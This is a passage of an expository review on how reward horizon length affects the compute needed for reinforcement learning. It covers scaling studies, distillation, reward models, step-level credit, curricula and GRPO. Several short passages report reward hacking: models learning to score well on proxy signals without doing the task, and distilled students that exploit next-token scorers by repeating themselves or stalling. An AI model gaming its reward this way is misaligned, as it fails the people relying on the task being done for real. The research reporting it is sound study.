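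These multipliers are approximate. They compare training at equal efficiency rather than equal accuracy, and the figures above 34 million digits are extrapolated past the end of the training runs. They also apply only to this task, because the balance between credit-assignment noise and a task's own noise can vary between tasks.

### Whether the exponent changes

Hilton and colleagues concluded that the horizon mostly changes the coefficient, not the exponent. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training language agents, repeats this finding but leaves out the "mostly". But the measured exponent fell from 0.80 at a horizon of 1 to 0.66 at a horizon of 256.

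Hilton and colleagues think the exponents fitted at long horizons are probably too low because the networks were under-trained. The larger networks finished training before they had become the most efficient choice at any level of performance, so the fit had to extrapolate. This explanation is reasonable, since the theory predicts a constant exponent once the horizon is long, but they didn't run the longer training that would confirm it.

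The difference between the exponents has little effect at the model sizes tested, but a large effect in a forecast. An exponent of 0.80 means compute grows as N^1.25, while 0.66 means it grows as N^1.53. If both held up to Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters, the multiplier for a horizon of 256 would rise from about 5 at a million parameters to about 1,000. If the true exponents are the same, it would stay at about 5.

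Other problems also make the exponents uncertain. Hilton and colleagues took snapshots from single training runs, although Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that each compute budget may need its own run with its own learning-rate schedule. Hilton and colleagues also had to exclude the early part of training to get a good fit, because the exponents varied during training. They advise against relying on any conclusion that depends on the precise values.

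The choice of task limits the results more than the measurement problems do. A wrong label has no effect on later steps. Random guessing earns a reward about one time in ten, so the network doesn't need to explore. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when rewards are rare or when early actions affect later ones.

### The factor of 2,000 between Dota 2 and MNIST

The largest multiplier in the study comes from comparing Dota 2 with MNIST at a horizon of 1. The two tasks had similar exponents, 0.76 and 0.80, but a network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to be compute-efficient. Hilton and colleagues consider Dota 2's longer horizon a plausible reason for the difference.

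Hilton and colleagues' fitted constants show that 2,000 is the ratio of compute. The ratio of steps is over 6,000, because the MNIST network used about three times as many FLOP per parameter on each step, since it applies the same parameters to many parts of the picture. They warn that such differences can distort comparisons between tasks, although they don't think this one explains the gap.

Dota 2 also has an opponent, far more varied situations, and actions with lasting effects, and the program that plays it needs a memory. Any of these could increase the training required. Coefficients can differ a lot even when feedback is immediate. Hilton and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues, who found that learning to generate small images took about 20 times as much training as learning to generate text.

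The digit experiment gives a rough check on how much of the gap the horizon could explain. A multiplier of 2,000 would require a horizon of about 140,000 steps on the line for the million-parameter network. OpenAI Five would need about five hours of play to take that many steps, while a full match lasts about 45 minutes. The balance between the two kinds of noise could be very different in Dota 2, so the horizon could still be the main cause. But other differences between the tasks probably account for much of the gap.

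Dota 2 may not have a single horizon. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the horizon depends on how long rewards take to follow the actions the network is currently learning. A beginner learns to hit an enemy, which is rewarded within seconds, while a stronger player learns strategy, which is rewarded minutes later. On this view, the horizon grows during training, and the discount factor only sets an upper limit on it.

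### Epoch's review of the exponents

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* collects exponents from different kinds of task, and they vary widely. One reader took the plausible range for α to be about 0.3 to 1.6. At 0.3, a network ten times larger needs twice as much data, and at 1.6 it needs 40 times as much. Hilton and colleagues' exponents alone range from 0.25 for MNIST to 1.5 for the easy mode of FruitBot.

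According to the review, many of the measurements are unreliable, so the scatter is not a refutation. A measurement of the horizon multiplier would be just as prone to error, because it also requires the best possible training at each setting. If the learning rate suits one horizon better than another, the resulting difference will look like an effect of the horizon. The fall in data requirements at Hilton and colleagues' shortest horizons is probably an example.

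The review's weak conclusion is that nobody can use the hypothesis in practice to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Besides the difficulty of measurement, its author points out that developers can train mostly on short tasks and only a little on long ones, so applying the final task's horizon to all of training would overestimate the compute.

The author suggests estimating each phase of training separately, with its own horizon. A simple experiment could test this idea: train a model on one task with several reward functions that have different horizons. This would be a better test than comparing Dota 2 with MNIST because the task would stay the same, but the author had not run it.

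### Board games of different sizes

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones stopped at 9 × 9 because that was the largest board on which an existing program could play perfectly and so provide a fixed standard.

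Increasing the board's width by one multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by 7 and the compute needed for any improvement over random play by 4. But once a network had started to improve, ten times as much compute added about 500 Elo points on every board, enough to win about 95 per cent of games against the earlier version. A larger board therefore shifted the curve of playing strength against compute towards more compute without changing its slope, much as a longer horizon did in the digit experiment.

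Six sevenfold increases multiply compute by about 118,000. The longest possible game grows only ninefold, from 9 moves to 81, so compute rose far faster than game length.

This isn't evidence against a linear multiplier, because a larger board changes much more than the length of the game. It has more possible moves and far more positions, and Jones also allowed larger networks for it. A longer game also doesn't delay all the feedback, because AlphaZero's search provides a target at every move.

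The study's method may be more useful for forecasting than its multipliers. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error fell exponentially as Jones added boards to the fit. If extrapolation also worked across horizons, researchers could measure the multiplier on short tasks that take little compute and use it to predict the multiplier for long ones. Jones varied board size rather than horizon, so his results don't show whether this would work.

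*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) compared two games of different lengths, again using AlphaZero. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into columns and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board.

| | Connect Four | Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in moves | 25.4 | 16.8 |
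| Maximum choices per turn | 7 | 288 |
| Exponent for playing strength and network size | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Exponent for playing strength and compute | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Exponent for best network size and compute | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The exponents are almost identical, which is consistent with the horizon leaving them unchanged. But the comparison is a weak test, because the average match lengths differ by a factor of only 1.5 and the game with shorter matches has about 40 times as many choices per turn.

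Neumann and Gros also deliberately left most training settings untuned, and they emphasized the existence of a regular relationship more than its exponents. Jones's results for Hex correspond to an exponent of about 1.3 for playing strength and compute, more than twice what Neumann and Gros found. They didn't know whether the games or the networks caused the difference.

Neumann and Gros later found exceptions to this pattern in Checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. In these games, many different lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late positions are unusually common in the training data. The larger networks became better at judging these common but unimportant positions and worse at judging important early ones.

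In Connect Four, the networks judged early positions more accurately than later ones because they had seen the early ones far more often. This held even though early positions are the furthest from the end of the game and take a conventional solver the longest to evaluate. How often a situation occurs can therefore matter more than how far it is from the final result, and a multiplier based on length alone can't account for this.

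### StarPilot and Craftax

The most careful study of scaling in single-player games is *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026). Zheng and colleagues trained networks on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which the player fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. Unlike Hilton and colleagues, they fitted the best batch size and learning rate for each compute budget and checked their predictions on larger runs. At ten times the compute used for the fit, the predicted network size was 31 per cent too high for StarPilot and 3 per cent too high for Craftax. They then used the fits to set up a Craftax run of 10^19 FLOP, which scored 54.0 per cent of the maximum, compared with a previous best of 20.6 per cent.

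All the StarPilot and Craftax runs used the same discount factor, 0.999, which gives a horizon of about 2,000 steps by Hilton and colleagues' definition. With 10^18 FLOP, the best StarPilot network trained on about 2.7 billion frames and the best Craftax network on about 38 billion, or 14 times as many. The networks had different designs, which may explain part of the gap. Still, two tasks can have the same discount factor and very different data requirements, so the discount factor is a poor guide to the multiplier for a new task.

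The exponents for the best network size were 0.44 for StarPilot and 0.43 for Craftax. Hilton and colleagues had found 0.65 for StarPilot in easy mode and 0.54 in hard mode, using a different training method and less tuning. So exponents for a single game can differ between studies by more than the change Hilton and colleagues saw between horizons of 1 and 256.

Craftax also had an irregularity at small budgets. The larger of two networks did better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks were replacing one skill with another. They first learned to fight enemies, which is easier, and then to find the entrance to the second level, which doesn't require fighting. A network that is replacing a skill doesn't need more capacity, so the smaller one benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute.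 They doubt that every reinforcement-learning task has a regular scaling law, and a task without one has no fixed coefficient for the horizon to multiply.

### Methods that learn from their own predictions

The studies of single-player games above used policy gradients. Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, instead choose actions by their predicted rewards. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) found in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* that the data and compute requirements of these methods follow regular curves too. They kept network size constant and didn't study the horizon.

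The experiments varied how many updates the network makes for each new step of experience. More updates reduce the data needed to reach a given score, but only down to a minimum, and beyond some point they increase the compute needed. The multiplier for data can therefore differ from the multiplier for compute. A developer could respond to a longer horizon by collecting more experience or by training more on old experience, but Cotra's formula allows only for collecting more.

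Park and colleagues varied the horizon using a version of the combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states, in which a wrong action sends the player back to the start. The network learned from recorded data that covered the whole lock evenly, so it didn't have to discover the right sequence.

They compared two forms of Q-learning. In the standard form, the training target for each prediction is the next reward plus the network's own prediction for the following state. An error in that prediction passes to the state before it, and so on back. In a lock with 4,096 states, an error can pass through about 4,000 predictions. The other form adds up the actual rewards over 64 steps before it uses a prediction, which reduces the number of predictions an error can pass through to 64.

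As the lock got longer, the standard form's performance fell faster than the 64-step form's. Its predictions matched their training targets about as well, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. Both forms had to learn the same values, so the gap can't be explained by a longer lock having more correct actions to memorise.

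Park and colleagues found similar problems in simulated robot tasks, even with up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and their performance often levelled off far below the maximum. On the hardest task, moving eight cubes, all four methods failed completely. Networks up to 35 times larger weren't enough either. Park and colleagues acknowledge that much larger networks with other settings might succeed, but the compute might be impractical.

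Using longer stretches of actual reward isn't always safe. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a method that learns only from fixed-length segments of recorded experience may be unable to tell good policies from bad ones, even with unlimited data.

The effect of a long horizon therefore depends on the learning method. In the digit experiment, a longer horizon added noise, which increased the compute needed to reach a given performance. In standard Q-learning, it adds bias, which can prevent the method from reaching that performance with any practical amount of compute. In that case, no finite multiplier describes the effect.

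## Methods that shorten the wait

Instead of waiting for the final result of a long task, developers can often train a model on a signal that arrives sooner, such as an expert's next action, a rating of an unfinished attempt, or success at a shorter version of the task. These signals are proxies, so they can be wrong, and a model may learn to score well on them without doing the task well. The most informative signals often require a teacher that can already do the task.

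In 2020, Cotra listed most of these methods as reasons the effective horizon might be much shorter than a task's length suggests. A model could imitate human experts or learn from people's ratings of its immediate behaviour. Developers could train it on short steps of reasoning, combine many steps to reach a better decision, and then train it to produce that decision directly. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones, and skills that need long practice might be simple enough to learn from a few examples.

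Her list also includes tasks that don't need a long horizon. Some valuable work comes in short episodes, such as a venture capitalist's assessment of a new company. In other work, the model acts only at the start of a long episode. For example, it might make a plan in an hour, and a simulation could then work out a year of consequences using little compute.

Cotra expected these tactics to require a lot of infrastructure and know-how. She found it more plausible that they would bring horizons down to a few subjective minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. By 2026, imitation, reward models and distillation (training one model on another's outputs or scores) were standard practice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek combined them. The company trained an expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Each expert learned first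 by imitating good examples and then by reinforcement learning guided by reward models. DeepSeek then distilled the experts into a single model. Curricula over task length and credit for individual steps are less established, and the experiments described here tested them only on models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Imitation and a little long practice

Imitation learning trains a model to predict an expert's next action, so the model gets feedback without waiting for the outcome. A model trained on the record of an expert's year-long project gets a loss on every token, even for decisions whose benefits appeared only months later. Pretraining applies the same method to text in general.

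On one view that Cotra describes, nearly all of the training can be prediction, which gives the model useful concepts. A small amount of further training then turns those concepts into human-level skills. The compute saved depends on how small that amount can be.

The opposing view is that long-horizon data has to make up perhaps 1 or 10 per cent of the total. If 1 per cent of the data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average horizon is about 3.7 days. Training then takes a hundredth of the compute needed if every data point lasted a year, but still over 300,000 times as much as with a one-second horizon. For the average to be one minute, only about one data point in 530,000 could last a year. Even at that ratio, Cotra's transformative model, which needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points, would require about 1.2 billion year-long attempts. Cotra leaned towards the view that long-horizon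 training dominates when she began her investigation, but she ended up very uncertain.

Imitation can also have diminishing returns. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, after imitating a larger model's responses to 400,000 prompts. Its score had risen with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and the company estimated that reaching 70 per cent would take about 2 million prompts. If the trend continued, 80 per cent would take about 10 million.

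On long tasks, the main weakness of imitation is that the student trains only on situations the teacher reached. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it reaches a situation its training didn't cover and is likely to make more mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this mismatch compounds over agents' long attempts. It also warns that a stronger teacher isn't always better, because small models sometimes learn more from smaller teachers' short solutions.

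Researchers disagree about how much the mismatch matters in practice. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that, with well-chosen settings, imitating teachers' recorded attempts could recover the abilities of several experts about as well as training on the student's own attempts.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by letting the student make the attempt while the teacher scores it. For each token x that the student chooses, the reward is

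log π_teacher(x) − log π_student(x),

where the two terms use the probabilities that the teacher and the student gave to x after the same preceding text. If both gave it a probability of 1/2, the reward is 0. If the student gave it 1/2 and the teacher only 1/200, the reward is −4.6. Thinking Machines set the discount factor to zero, which made the horizon one token. The student doesn't even have to finish the attempt.

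Thinking Machines illustrated the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what came before. An outcome reward would have penalised every token equally.

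The measured savings are large, although the comparisons differ in what they count.

| Comparison | On-policy distillation | Alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 score, measured by the developers of the Qwen models | 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours | Reinforcement learning: 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours | About 10 times |
| Raising the score from 60% to 70%, measured by Thinking Machines | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP | More imitation: 1.5 to 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP (extrapolated) | 9 to 30 times |
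| Matching a model trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting point | Under 10 updates | Reinforcement learning: 70 updates | 50 to 100 times in compute |

The saving over further imitation is a factor of 9 if the teacher's solutions already exist and a factor of 30 if the developer has to generate them. It also depends on the estimate of 2 million prompts, which this experiment did not test.

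Starting from the same model, distillation matched the performance of reinforcement learning with 50 to 100 times less compute, which makes this the cleanest comparison between frequent and delayed feedback. But the teacher was the model that reinforcement learning had just produced. Training that teacher and then distilling it takes slightly more compute than reinforcement learning alone, so a developer saves compute only when training more students from the same teacher. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for good strategies, while distillation only has to teach the final strategy. Part of the saving also came from shorter attempts and smaller batches.

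Thinking Machines called the teacher's score "unhackable", because a low penalty always means the teacher would probably have behaved the same way. Later work found that a next-token score can still miss failures that would be obvious from the whole attempt. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that start repeating themselves. Once the text is repetitive, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the penalty is close to zero even though the response is useless. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) found a similar problem in agent tasks. The teacher could finish the task from the situations the student had reached, but its next-token scores still let the student delay.

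Looking further ahead can also make feedback noisier. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested this in a simple navigation task where the student and the teacher had first trained to reach different targets. When the directions to the two targets differed by 30 or 45 degrees, the student could learn from either per-token scores or scores added up over the rest of the attempt. At 60 degrees or more, the student was more likely to enter regions where the teacher's feedback was unreliable, and adding up the scores passed this noise back to earlier actions.

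A better per-token signal can help. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens at each position, instead of only the one the student had chosen. This comparison, together with changes to how the student generated text and how the loss treated special tokens, improved performance by 19.8 per cent over the standard method.

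The choice of teacher also affects whether distillation works. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher tested, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, failed to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The best predictor of success was whether the teacher's token scores distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

Distillation can hold a student to about its teacher's level, even when the teacher is good. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained a model on four reasoning tasks, with a specialist teacher for each. Distillation quickly approached the specialists' average score of 44.7 and then levelled off. Reinforcement learning on all four tasks improved more slowly but reached 47.7. A third method, which used the teachers to strengthen part of the update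 from the outcome reward, reached 58.8 and beat the specialists on every task. Early feedback from the teachers was therefore most useful when combined with the outcome reward, which could take the student past them.

### Teachers made by search

When no better model exists, developers can use a model as its own teacher by giving it more time. Expert iteration lets a model search, reason at length or try many times, and then trains it to produce the best result directly. The process then repeats with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero did this with its search over moves.

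Cotra's example for language models is the decision to sell a company. A founder might reason that the offer is good because the company is worth less, and that it is worth less because a higher valuation would need many more users. Each step is short, and someone can judge it without waiting for the outcome of the sale. If a model can learn the steps, a long chain of them may produce a better decision than its immediate answer. Training the model to imitate that decision then has a short horizon.

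Expert iteration works only if the slow process is better than the fast one and there is some way to recognise a good result. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of problems in one attempt and a test can identify correct solutions. Twenty attempts at a typical problem then have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution, and imitating that solution gives feedback on every token. If the model succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. Expert iteration therefore makes better use of a success once found, but finding one may still require the long wait. Without a way to check solutions, the model may learn to repeat its own mistakes more confidently.

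*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* cites expert iteration and pretraining as reasons to lean towards shorter horizons, because both have already turned long-horizon tasks into shorter learning problems.

A related approach trains specialists with reinforcement learning and then distils them into one model. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes this as increasingly common among leading developers. *Motif 3* (2026) reports using seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. During distillation, both projects trained the final model only on the specialists' scores, without task rewards. The Solar report argues that adding the rewards would be largely redundant, since the specialists' behaviour already reflects them. The final model thus gets feedback on every token. The specialists still had to learn from their own rewards, however, so any estimate of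 total compute should include their training.

### Reward models

People can also supply early feedback without being able to do the task themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge the model's behaviour and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. Cotra compares this to parents who approve when a child brushes their teeth. The child responds to the approval immediately, although the benefit of brushing comes years later.

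A reward model saves human effort if judging a task is simpler than doing it. With Cotra's α of 0.8, a reward model with a hundredth of the main model's parameters would need about a fortieth as many data points. Once trained, it can score far more attempts than people could rate.

Rating a model's output mainly removes the wait for consequences in the world. For example, a rating of a business plan can replace waiting a year to see whether the plan works. But the model still has to write the whole plan before it gets the rating.

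A reward model trained on human ratings works only as far as the raters understand what leads to good outcomes. They may prefer a confident plan to a sound one, and the reward model will learn that preference. The reward model also makes errors of its own, so training can push the main model toward answers that score higher than they should.

### Credit for individual steps

Developers can shorten the wait within an attempt by using process rewards, which score individual steps. They can estimate a step's score by continuing the task several times from that step and counting the successes. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed when started just before an action, but only 2 of 8 succeed when started just after it, the action was probably a mistake.

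This takes a lot of compute. In a 50-step task, eight continuations from every step would add about 10,000 steps, or 200 times the length of the original attempt. A developer can instead use a limited number of continuations to train a model that predicts the scores. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes several alternatives, including models that infer step rewards from final results without step-by-step labels.

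Other methods for language agents use information that becomes available only later. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) describes *TRACE*, which calculates a reward for each turn from the probability that a fixed model gives to the correct answer. For example, a search might earn credit for making the correct answer more probable. This requires already knowing the correct answer. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses a finished attempt to work out how much each step contributed, without training a separate value function.

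Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, used the model's own notes. Their agents answered questions by searching documents over many turns and got a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. When an attempt became too long, the agent summarised it and cited the turns that had supplied important evidence. The training program then compared the citations across several attempts at the same question:

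- If at least two successful attempts cited a similar turn and no failed attempt did, the turn got a large bonus.
- If at least two failed attempts cited it and no successful attempt did, it got a larger penalty.
- If both successful and failed attempts cited it, it got no bonus.

Other cited turns in successful attempts got a smaller bonus. Without the comparison between attempts, the model could have gained credit just by citing every turn.

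On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult search questions, the method beat the best competing reinforcement-learning method by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test set had only 83 questions, so these gains are about seven and five questions. The method also gained 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research tests. These results measure accuracy, so they don't directly show how much compute the method saves.

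The method of Yin and colleagues shortens only the effective horizon, because the final reward still arrives at the end of the attempt. It also needs some attempts at each question to succeed and others to fail.

More detailed credit can also be noisier, because comparing a few attempts may credit a bad step that happened to precede a lucky recovery. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, reduced this problem by giving each step estimate a weight that depends on

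variance due to the chosen action / total variance.

If the choice of action explains only a quarter of the variation in results, the ratio is 0.25, and the training program relies more on the result of the whole attempt. The method consistently outperformed the alternatives in three simulated agent environments.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes step-level and whole-attempt credit, but sets the mixture based on how improbable the model's response was. In two of the same environments, its method had the highest average success rate of those compared. Both results suggest that more frequent feedback isn't always better.

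### Subgoals

Dividing a task into subgoals can also shorten the wait. Park and colleagues tried this on the simulated robot tasks where standard methods had levelled off despite a billion recorded steps. They trained one policy to choose a subgoal, such as the next position of a cube, and another to choose the movements that reach it. Neither policy has to learn which movement to make next to reach a distant goal.

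SHARSA trains two policies, one above the other. The higher policy learns from recorded behaviour to propose several subgoals, and the method picks the one that a value function scores highest. That value function is trained on actual rewards summed over many steps, plus a prediction of the rewards after that. The lower policy learns to reach the chosen subgoal by imitating recorded movements that reached similar ones. Its training signal therefore comes from a nearby state in the recording, which the robot reached long before any final goal.

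SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods tested that made real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four. On the hardest, moving eight cubes, methods without subgoals had little or no success. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, so it needs good examples of the pieces of a task, though not of the whole task. Park and colleagues say that two levels reduce the build-up of errors but don't eliminate it, and they leave open how to extend the method to horizons of any length.

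### From short tasks to long ones

A curriculum starts with short tasks, where success is common, and gradually lengthens them. *h1* tested this by chaining school mathematics problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. The model got a reward only if the final answer was right. Developers can make these chains automatically from existing problems, without labelling the intermediate steps.

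In the main experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The alternatives in the table used the same amount of compute.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
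| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Even mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum up to four | 85.5% | 57.1% | 40.1% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum nearly tripled accuracy on chains of five, and almost all of that gain came before the model trained on any chain of that length. Training only on chains of five made the model worse at them, as one would expect if successes were too rare to learn from. With the even mixture, accuracy on chains of two fell from 35 to 13 per cent, although the mixture included many short chains. Something other than a lack of successes probably went wrong in that run, so comparing the curriculum with it may exaggerate the curriculum's advantage.

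The theory in *h1* predicts a much larger saving for longer tasks. If the model masters each length before moving to the next, most attempts reach the new step, and the number of attempts needed per update grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than exponentially. Rewarding every step gives the same improvement as a curriculum. But to have an even chance of completing 100 steps, a model has to get each one right 99.3 per cent of the time. The model in the experiment moved on from chains of two at 56 per cent accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test the theory under the conditions the theory assumes.

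A curriculum can also reduce the number of scarce long examples needed, but it uses more compute. When *h1* moderately shifted its training mix from long chains to short ones, final accuracy stayed about the same, but the model processed more tokens in total.

Cotra used a simple calculation to show how much the savings from a curriculum depend on transfer between horizon lengths. Suppose there are ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the last. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. If q is 0.8, the average horizon is about 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is about 4.4 years. A curriculum therefore saves little if each new timescale still requires a lot of practice.

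In the best case, training on short tasks teaches a model a rule that works at any length. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would probably learn the general rules. *h1* found partial transfer. Practising single problems made the model better at them but hardly helped with chains of five, so it also had to learn to carry results from one problem to the next. Training on chains taught some of that skill. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1 to 10.5 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems, and accuracy on a set of logic problems rose from 23 to 47 per cent. Performance on geometry got slightly worse. On chains of eight, longer than any in training, accuracy rose from zero to only 2.2 per cent, so the model hadn't learned a rule that works reliably at any length.

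## One reward for a long answer

In much of the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, feedback comes only after the whole answer is finished. The model writes an answer thousands of tokens long, a program checks the final result, and every token gets the same credit. A 10,000-token answer therefore has a horizon length of 10,000 tokens. By one way of counting, a token of this training provides tens of thousands of times less information than a token of pretraining. The training has still produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and in at least one well-documented case it used a small fraction of the compute that pretraining took.

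### Group-relative policy optimization

A common method is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. According to *OR Else* (2026), it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek later used this kind of training at a larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, training works like this:

1. The model makes several separate attempts, or rollouts, often 16.
2. A program checks each final answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.
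3. The training program calculates the credit for attempt i from all the rewards in the group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It gives that credit to every token in the attempt and uses the policy gradient to update the model.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a credit of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The table gives the credits for other results.

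| Successes out of 8 | Credit for each success | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The mean serves as the baseline, so the developer doesn't have to train a value function. But every token in an answer gets the same credit, so if a successful attempt includes 2,000 tokens on a wrong idea, those tokens also get +1.73.

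When all the attempts succeed or all fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 1 per cent, that happens to 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better final performance by excluding such groups. Permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90 per cent of the time also helped. Training went about as well when they subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

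### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 50 per cent, and less when the result is easier to guess. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a success carries 6.6 bits, but a failure carries only 0.014, and the average is 0.08.

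*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares this with pretraining. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits if every token is equally likely. A model that has learned about language can guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. The table uses his 3-bit figure and assumes an attempt of 10,000 tokens.

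| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 64,000 times |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 times |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 2.6 million times |

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, a model closely related to R1. The training took 10,400 updates, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem. That makes 5.3 million attempts, which provide at most 5.3 million bits of information. At 3 bits per token, pretraining provides that much in about 1.8 million tokens, fewer than the 3.2 million GPT-3 used in a single full-sized update.

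If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few parameters. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training about 3 million additional parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. The run on the harder problems had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, and provided at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits in total. In supervised training, where the model gets a loss on every token, small LoRAs fell behind once they ran out of capacity.

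The result fits the bit count, but it could also mean that the model needed only a small adjustment to solve these problems. In that case, 3 million parameters might have been enough even with much richer feedback.

### What a bit is worth

Ord gives several reasons to discount his own comparison. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and real training may fall well short of them. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, while many of the bits in pretraining encode details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

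*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, expands on this last point. Most tokens in a text have little to do with whether an attempt at a given task will succeed, so most of the pretraining gradient is noise for that task, while the reward measures only success. The essay adds that a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, which would explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates.

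A model may need only a few bits of information. Suppose it knows 16 ways to approach a kind of problem and uses them equally often, but only one works. Identifying that one takes 4 bits. Learning the approach from nothing, along with the language and mathematics it depends on, would take far more.

Some evidence suggests that training does select approaches in this way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared a 14-billion-parameter model's answers before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from each version and used a language model to identify the approach in each answer. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the trained model used only one of the original model's three approaches.

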